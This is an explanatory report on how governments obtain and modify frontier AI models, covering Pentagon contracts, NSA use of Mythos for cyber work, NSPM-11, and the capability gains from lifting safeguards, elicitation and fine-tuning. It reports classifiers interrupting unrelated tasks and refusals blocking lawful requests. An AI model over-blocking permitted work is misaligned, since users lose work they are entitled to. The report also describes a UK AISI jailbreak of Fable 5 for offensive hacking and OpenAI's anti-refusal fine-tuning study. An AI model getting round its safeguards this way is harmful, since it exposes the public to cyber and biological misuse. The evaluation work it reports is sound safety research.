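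The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and xAI train frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Reflection is a startup that makes open-source models. Michael said the department wanted several kinds of supplier because it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", a remark plainly aimed at Anthropic.

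OpenAI has the widest range of known arrangements. It runs a service for unclassified work, has a model on government hardware at Los Alamos, and is approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's and xAI's tools for military scenarios, and that the new agreements extended them to everyday operations. News of Google's agreement had come out earlier that week.

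It is much harder to say whether OpenAI, Google or xAI supplies a version like Claude Gov. DW reported that the Pentagon said it would use the companies' technology for "lawful operational use", but that phrase only describes what officials may do with a model. A standard model with its usual refusal training could still refuse a lawful request. To prevent this, a company would have to fine-tune the model, change its instructions or adjust its filters. The three companies may well have done so, but the Pentagon's announcement gave no such details. In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails either.

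### The NSA and Mythos

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources. The first reports came in April 2026, soon after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one said other parts of the Defense Department were too. Anthropic had named only 12 of the organisations, and one source said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model, though most other organisations with access were looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

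Later reports suggested that the NSA had started in the same way. The agency first used Mythos on its own systems and then began looking for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive work. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). They did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only setting up and customising the model.

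Other outlets repeated the story with varying confidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the agency is already using Mythos in offensive operations, while TechRepublic reports that it is starting to explore the possibility. TechRepublic's more cautious version fits better with what the Financial Times' sources said they knew.

In August the New York Times reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an experimental basis. According to Defense One's summary, the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This supports earlier reports that the agency had the model and was interested in offensive uses. But "experimental" suggests that, at least in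 the work these officials described, the NSA was still finding out what Mythos could do.

Kosiba's remarks that month were on the record, but they confirmed much less. He said that the NSA wanted every model, that the frontier companies were in many conversations, and that a human would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. He did not mention Mythos by name in the remarks Defense One quoted. Three news organisations, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the NSA has used Mythos, which is strong reason to believe that it has. There is only weak evidence that the agency has used the model to break into a foreign network.

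The engineers may matter more than the access in determining who is ahead. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims* describes the engineers as customising the model for "specialized applications", which could mean writing better instructions, connecting the agency's tools or fine-tuning on the agency's data. Fine-tuning on secret data could give the NSA a narrow lead over Anthropic, but none of the reports establishes that the engineers did this. Anthropic's employees would also have helped to build any such version, so the company might learn something from the work even if it could not keep the data or the weights.

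Anthropic's published usage exceptions do not explain the reported offensive work, because they leave the ban on malicious cyber operations in place. Anthropic may not regard lawful espionage by the US government as malicious, or it may have agreed to separate terms. Defense One mentions "carveouts" between the agency and Anthropic but does not describe them.

### The adoption and adaptation pillars of NSPM-11

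On 5 June 2026, in the same week as the Financial Times report, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The first two deal most directly with how agencies get models.

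The memorandum's adoption pillar requires agencies to identify missions where AI would help and remove unnecessary barriers to using it. They must also work closely enough with companies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". The defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The White House evidently thought that many of its own officials had less advanced models than ordinary customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government has many secret, superior models.

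Under the adaptation pillar, agencies should adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers to its intended use. If a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, they may use a version that a company or the agency has customised, or develop their own. An agency that only needs to search secret reports could therefore combine a commercial model with retrieval. One with an unusual task, such as interpreting a rare kind of signal, could justify fine-tuning a model or building one.

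Agencies should share the results where possible. The memorandum also called for "joint AI data and model exchanges" by 3 October. These would let agencies on separate secure networks use the same models and data, which could spare one agency from repeating another's work. But a model fine-tuned on one agency's secrets may reveal them to another agency's staff, so versions that contain no secrets will be the easiest to share.

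The assurance pillar affects the choice of hosting because it requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. With a company-run service, only the contract stops the developer from switching the model off. A copy on government hardware gives much stronger protection, but the agency then needs its own chips and staff to run it, and a new copy whenever it wants a better model.

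The memorandum called for a plan within 90 days to give national security agencies enough computing power to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The plan would include new high-security AI facilities if Congress provides the money. The memorandum lets agencies develop AI themselves, but sets no goal of training a frontier model from scratch.

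## How much more can a modified model do than the public one?

A modified model can outperform the public version because it no longer withholds answers it could already give, because its users are better at drawing out its abilities, or because further training has taught it something new. An agency may benefit from all three at once. Since the developer starts with the same weights, outsiders have to separate these effects to judge whether the agency is ahead.

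### Safeguards, elicitation and new skills

Removing refusals and filters exposes ability that the model already has, but the model learns nothing new.

Elicitation draws out more of a model's ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes substantial expertise in both the science and the use of language models.

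Fine-tuning on new data can make a model more skilled, usually only in the field the data cover. It can also teach a model to use its existing knowledge more reliably, so testers can't tell from a higher score alone whether the model learned something new.

All of these improvements start from weights that the developer trained and still has, so the developer can make the same changes itself, except for fine-tuning on data that an agency keeps secret. Such fine-tuning is therefore probably an agency's best chance of making a model do something that its developer cannot make it do.

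### An invented example with 100 security tasks

Suppose a company's public model completes 15 of 100 security tasks because its safeguards block most of the others. The same model without safeguards completes 45. After an agency fine-tunes it on the agency's own data, it completes 60. Meanwhile, the developer has trained its next model, which completes 70 without special security training.

| Version | Tasks completed | Change from the row above | Where the change comes from |
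|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 15 | | |
| Same model without safeguards | 45 | +30 | Access: the model could already do these tasks |
| Same model, fine-tuned by the agency | 60 | +15 | Capability in one field: new skill, better elicitation or both |
| The developer's next internal model | 70 | +10 | Capability: a stronger model |

The agency's version completes 60 tasks and the public one completes 15, but 30 of the 45 extra tasks come from access alone. An official who compares only the two totals might wrongly conclude that the government's model is four times as good.

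The 15 tasks the agency gained by fine-tuning may not all reflect new skill either. Testers could check this by giving the unmodified model better tools and more attempts. If it then completed 52 tasks, elicitation would account for 7 of the 15, and fine-tuning would have added at most 8.

The developer is ahead overall, and it could also fine-tune its newer model. But the totals do not show which tasks each model completed. If the agency's model can do six tasks that the newer one cannot, the agency is ahead on those six. If they all involve one type of foreign equipment, they could matter more to the agency than the other 94.

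An older specialised model has a good chance of beating a newer general one when a task depends on facts or examples that only the agency has. Its chances are much worse when the task depends on planning, persistence and skilful use of tools, which tend to improve with each new general model.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's paired releases come closest to a natural experiment on safeguards, because each Fable model has the same weights as the Mythos model with the same number. Any difference between the two therefore comes from the safeguards.

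Unfortunately, Anthropic does not publish Fable's scores on its cyber tests. It says that the classifiers intervened consistently in all of them, so Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers most blocked requests. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The best available comparison is therefore between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. These are the main scores that Anthropic published in June 2026:

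| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known software flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw that crashes up-to-date open-source software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turning such a flaw into at least a basic means of attack | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Average progress towards a full attack on Chrome's code engine | 78% | 40% |
| Writing a working exploit for known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences absent | 88.4% | 8.8% |
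| Answering questions about virology experiments | 56% | 47% |
| Fixing errors in molecular biology protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Predicting how mutations affect proteins (100% would be perfect) | 44.8% | 39.6% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |

The gap in cyber ability depends heavily on the stage of the attack. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are nearly equal at reproducing a flaw from a description, but Mythos 5 is ten times as likely to write a working exploit for Firefox. Opus 4.8 often got partway to a working exploit but could not finish it.

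In biology and chemistry, the gaps in the table are only about 4 to 9 percentage points. On the virology questions, even Opus 4.8 scored twice as high as the human experts, who averaged 22%. But the difference between the help a government and the public can get with a biological weapon may be larger than these gaps, because Opus 4.8 has its own filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, and an ordinary user may get no answer to the worst requests.

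Opus 4.8 is also a different and weaker model, so the table shows what Fable's users lose, not the effect of safeguards on a single set of weights. The next pair allows a more direct comparison. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) attributes the loss to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

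The same blogger describes how users mistook a change in access for a change in the model. When Fable 5 returned in July after the export-control dispute, many complained that it had become less intelligent. Outside testers found that its weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic can widen or narrow the gap between the modified and public models without further training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Large companies can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code.

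Skilled users can recover some of the blocked ability. UK AISI's testers found a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. Anthropic published these as interim results from a short test, so they don't establish how long a determined attacker would need.

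### How long an older restricted model stays ahead

Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, wrote working exploits in 98% of the Firefox attempts. Opus 5, then the newest Opus model, did so in 52% with its safeguards off. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document.

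Anthropic's test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities also supports this. Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more of them than Mythos 5.1, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). That puts Mythos 5.1 at about 78%, slightly below the 81.3% that Opus 5.5 found without safeguards.

An agency that had only Mythos 5.1 would therefore have fallen behind Anthropic by late September, if not earlier. It might still have been ahead of the public in offensive cyber work, because the public version of Opus 5.5 had cyber safeguards.

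However, new models do not beat old ones at everything. Mythos Preview, the April model, did slightly better than Mythos 5 at fixing biology protocols (69.6% against 66.7%). It was also the only model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 failed every time. UK AISI tested early copies of Mythos 5, so the final version may have been better. Still, an agency might have good reason to keep an older model for some jobs, and in both cases the older model did better without any special training by the agency.

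### Could public models reproduce Mythos's findings?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, sceptics objected that public models could do much of what it could. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. If public models could do everything Mythos did, access to Mythos would be worth very little to a government.

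But recognising a flaw is only part of an attack. A model may spot a mistake when shown the right piece of code, yet miss it among millions of lines. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines public results from about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was about three months ahead. The disagreement arose partly because some tests used an earlier, weaker copy of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

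The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to more than three times its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a much better model. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had.

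Anthropic's later results fit this distinction. In its test on open-source software, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each produced a crash in about 79% of cases, but they took full control of the program 4, 13 and 17 times, respectively. Anthropic separately reports that, on ExploitBench, every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only the newer ones got any further.

Models that find about the same number of flaws can still find different ones. The security firm Echo had Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 examine three pieces of open-source software. Only one of the 121 possible flaws appeared in all three models' results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Mythos produced 25 findings that passed an automated check, compared with 9 for GLM-5.3 and 8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Echo ran each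 model only once, and a second run of Mythos might also have found different flaws, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

The sceptics' claim therefore holds up fairly well for recognising flaws, but badly for exploiting them. Fable's classifiers also block exploit writing more firmly than anything else, so a government with Mythos has its largest advantage over the public in that task.

### How much better elicitation can add

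*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the value of elicitation by how many times more training computation would produce the same improvement, a measure it calls the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose access to a web browser raises a model's test score from 50 to 60. If the developer would have needed five times as much training computation to reach 60 without the browser, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

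"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, software that organises a model's work, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and ways of generating extra training data. Most of the examples improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

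On those figures, an agency with a small fraction of a developer's budget could get a large improvement. But each estimate applies to a particular test, and a browser that improves factual question answering as much as five times the computation would may not help with algebra at all. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results rather than new experiments. Developers now build many such improvements into their models before release, so an agency that adds them again may gain much less than the 2023 estimates suggest.

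More recent tests measure completed tasks, and the gains vary widely. On ExploitBench, Anthropic first let each model work without interruption, then ran the test again with software that told the model to keep trying if it gave up early. Mythos 5's average rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 steps out of 16, and Mythos 5.1's rose from 11.80 to 12.61.

The choice of method mattered much more in an experiment on 21 known logic bugs, which are mistakes that make a program break one of its own rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it reviewed the code and tested its own theories, but none when it used either of two more automated techniques. A customer who had tried only those techniques could have concluded that the model was useless for this work.

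An agency that is exceptionally good at elicitation may get ahead of the developer for a while, but the developer can use the same methods on a newer model.

### What OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning achieved

The most detailed public study of how much fine-tuning can add to a model's capabilities comes from OpenAI. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company studied how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Many government agencies would fit that description.

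The researchers worked on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They first rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. They then made two specialised versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. The biology version trained with a web browser on questions from several expert collections. The cyber version trained on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

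OpenAI's o3 was the main comparison. For biology the researchers used a helpful-only copy, and for cybersecurity they used the ordinary model because it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune those.

Fine-tuning raised biology scores substantially. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Much of that increase came from ending the refusals, since the model already had a lot of the knowledge. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data specifically for that weakness.

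The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Cybersecurity training achieved very little. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to expose. The researchers also tried imitating successful solutions and choosing the best of several next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

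Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising ideas too soon. Training on more examples of computer break-ins is unlikely to fix those faults, but a better general model may not have them.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" danger level. The company wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that result. But it used its best training methods, and outsiders can repeat the work because the weights are public.

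The study's results are probably not an upper limit on what a government could gain by modifying a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and included no real flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. An intelligence agency may have many such flaws. The results also come from a 2025 model that was poor at long tasks. Specialised data could add more to a 2026 model that can plan and use tools well, or less if its earlier training already covered most of the same material.

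### What classified data could add

An agency might have information about undisclosed software flaws, technical details of foreign equipment, or years of intercepted messages in a rare dialect. It could give the model this material through retrieval or fine-tuning.

Anthropic's test with 21 logic bugs gives a rough idea of how much the right information can help a model. When the researchers told Mythos 5 which rule each program was supposed to follow, its code review found 20 of the bugs, up from 11. Mythos 5.2, two versions newer, found 15 without being told the rules, so on this test the information helped more than two rounds of improvement to the model.

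The comparison overstates how much secret data would help, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the program had broken, and an agency's files would seldom be so precise. But Mythos 5.2 may have had unintended help of its own. Help Net Security notes that Opus 5 and later models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing the code.

More training material on a subject does not always make a model better at it. OpenAI cut several biology collections in gpt-oss's original training data by about half. Its researchers expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had the same cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well. An agency that adds a large archive to a model's training may likewise gain little if the model can already work out most of what it would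 learn from the archive.

Public evidence is not enough to determine how much classified data improves a model. Anthropic released no test scores with Claude Gov, and the press reports on the NSA's use of Mythos include none. A useful test would compare the same model before and after it received the secret data, with the same safeguards and tools, on tasks it had not seen in training. To find out whether the government was ahead of the developer, testers would also need to run the developer's newest internal model on those tasks, but an agency could not easily give the tasks to a company without revealing what it knows.

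## Does any government have stronger models than the developers?

Governments very probably do not have stronger models than the developers, if "stronger" means better at most kinds of work. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government has trained its own frontier model. That does not rule out a secret one, because intelligence agencies have hidden important technical discoveries before. The answer therefore depends on how much a government would have to hide to overtake the developers.

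### The case for a hidden lead

The best precedents for a secret government lead come from cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, realised that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical ways to do it, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson soon after. American academics reinvented both methods and published them in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until 1997. These "public-key" methods now protect most internet traffic.

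American cryptographers held a longer lead by keeping a method secret. In the mid-1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks and government offices used for decades. The designers already knew about differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how small changes in a message alter the coded result. They made the cipher resistant to it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics published it only around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave this account in 1994.

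Both discoveries needed only a few people and little equipment, so outsiders had nothing to notice. The equivalent in AI would be a better training method, which is the hardest kind of secret lead to rule out. If government mathematicians had found a way to train models with a twentieth of the usual computing power, they might match the developers with a machine small enough to hide.

US intelligence agencies might also be able to pay for a leading system without the public noticing. Developing one takes hundreds of millions of dollars. The agencies had a budget of about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024, and the government publishes little more than the total.

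*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe top models for weaknesses. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, and some of their best tools have long been secret. The agency could also train a model on its secret data.

Several organisations can still keep a secret about AI for a while. According to VandeHei, the administration and the leading developers had been discussing newly found weaknesses in encryption since the summer of 2026, but the public did not learn of them until December.

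### What a secret programme would have to hide

A government could pay for one training run from a secret budget, but staying ahead would cost much more. Anthropic alone finished three new models between July and October 2026, and developers run many experiments before each big training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $50 billion is nearly half the combined 2024 budget of all US intelligence agencies. Epoch AI also reports that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year.

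Public government budgets for AI are far smaller. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

The comparison with OpenAI is somewhat unfair, because the company uses many of its chips to serve customers and a secret programme would have few users. But even a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget would be $5 billion a year. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA's whole budget for 2013 was about $11 billion. The budget has probably grown since, but a $5 billion programme would still be among the agency's largest.

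The computers are easier to compare. The table gives each site's AI computing power in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The company figures come from Epoch AI, and the government figures are rough conversions from the number and type of chips.

| Machine or site | Owner | H100 equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US Energy Department | about 44,000 | running since 2024 |
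| Solstice | US Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | about 250,000 | announced October 2025 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 | March 2026 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | May 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.1 million | projected for July 2026 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | projected for January 2028 |

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the world's fastest scientific supercomputer when it opened. Meta's Prometheus has about 17 times as much computing power for AI. Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory, would narrow the gap considerably, but xAI's Colossus 2 would still be more than four times as large. A developer can also spread its work over several sites. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025.

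Having the most chips does not guarantee the best model. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet the two companies' models were close in capability. A government with a few hundred thousand chips and excellent researchers might therefore come near the frontier. With only El Capitan, it would need far better training methods than the developers have to do the same.

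The Energy Department's plans do not suggest that it has a stronger model than the developers. Solstice is part of the same effort as the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and to train AI models for research. Within a month the department had signed cooperation agreements with two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the government's most prominent AI science project relies on the developers.

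Private companies have overtaken the public sector in AI supercomputing since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the total computing power of AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. According to Epoch AI, total public computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, while the private total grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing power rises by half every year.

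These figures come from a dataset that covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues built it from public information, so it would not include a secret government machine. They think they may have missed more private machines than public ones, because companies publish less about their systems. That reasoning makes sense for universities and ordinary government laboratories, but it may not apply to an intelligence agency.

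The better argument is that the largest machines are hard to hide. A frontier-scale site needs hundreds of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, a power connection the size of a city's, and large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI projects that if the trends up to 2025 continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

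An agency could rent computing power instead of building its own supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can use private supercomputers through cloud services, and Amazon already runs data centres for secret and top-secret work. But the cloud company would notice a customer using hundreds of thousands of chips for months, even if it could not see what they were computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell or develop frontier models, or invest in companies that do, so the government would be relying on the industry it was trying to overtake to keep the project secret.

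Earlier secret projects also depended on companies. Buchanan and Collins (*The AI Grand Bargain*, 2025) note that the Manhattan Project needed DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler. The government hired them for their industrial skills but directed the science itself, whereas in AI the companies also employ the scientists.

Recruiting those scientists in secret would be difficult. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study which found that 70% of top US-based AI researchers between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but a secret laboratory could not hire many of the others because a US security clearance normally requires citizenship. The laboratory would also pay far less than the companies. The Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, but Buchanan and Collins wrote in late 2025 that many had since left or been fired.

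China's government would be short of chips rather than electricity. According to Buchanan and Collins, China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has added over 90 gigawatts of clean power in some months, so a secret site would be easier to power. But China cannot make advanced AI chips in large quantities. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, one of the Chinese sites that Epoch AI tracks, had the equivalent of about 66,000 H100s in September 2025. A secret programme would have to take scarce chips from companies such as Alibaba or buy smuggled ones, and it would still have to overtake American developers that have many more.

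### What officials say, and how much it proves

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", which suggests the agency felt it needed them. Defense One reports that he also said the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades and that the change now was in "what these models can actually do". Those decades of use do not necessarily mean the NSA has a hidden lead, because AI is a broad term that could include simple programs an agency might have used to sort intercepted messages since the 1980s.

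Ben Buchanan, who was the White House's special adviser on AI under President Biden, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that people in defence and intelligence will answer that they funded AI research in the 1980s. He thinks the more important question is how quickly an agency can start using a new model after Google or Anthropic releases it.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost exclusively from the private sector. He and Tantum Collins, who worked on technology at the National Security Council until 2025, wrote that scaling up AI "has been essentially a private-sector activity". They said the government "is not inventing" the technology and "knows worryingly little" about it.

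These witnesses are informed, but none of them can settle the question. Buchanan acknowledged that he had never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, and the government restricts its most secret programmes to people who need to know about them. Both he and Collins left in 2025, so they cannot speak for anything that began later. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, and both men were arguing for closer cooperation between government and industry, which is easier to justify if the government is behind. An official who did know of a superior secret model would have to talk as if it did not exist.

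The government's actions are better evidence than officials' statements, because a pretence is harder to keep up through policy. The June memorandum NSPM-11, for example, was meant to give national security staff models as good as the public's. A small group could conceivably have been keeping a better model to itself, but the government would then have been depriving most of its analysts of its best tool while spending heavily on a worse one.

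### The developers' unreleased models

Secret models do exist, as people outside the industry imagine, but the clearest evidence is of models held by the developers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to a Retraction Watch report, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, with very little human help.

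The results are hard to explain unless the internal model was stronger than the public ones. Mathematicians had been using the public models for months, and someone would probably have noticed if those models could produce hundreds of new results from single prompts. Internal models are not always stronger, though, because a model can also be unreleased because it is unfinished or too expensive to run.

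Anthropic's research followed the same pattern. At the end of November it published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the company said it had found the results with unreleased Claude models. Five days before the papers appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written, correctly, that the developers were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography.

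The government does see some internal models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These reviews could tell officials a great deal about how far ahead the companies are, but the models they cover are the companies' own.

### A test in the NSA's own field

Breaking codes is one of the NSA's main jobs, so if the agency had a secret model stronger than the developers', it would surely have tried it on encryption early. The companies' discoveries in 2026 are therefore an unusually good test of whether such a model exists.

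According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing far faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news "spooked" the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed.

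On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

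Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates.

The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), who had not seen the discoveries, soon compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common in web browsers and messaging apps, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had not seen the discoveries either, but its engineers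 decided to assume that well-resourced states might now be able to break at least one widely used system.

Whether any agency already knew of the weakness is not public. The best evidence that none did is a statement by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest foreign partner, and Whitehouse said it had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. If the NSA had known for years, either it had apparently not told the centre or Whitehouse was protecting the secret.

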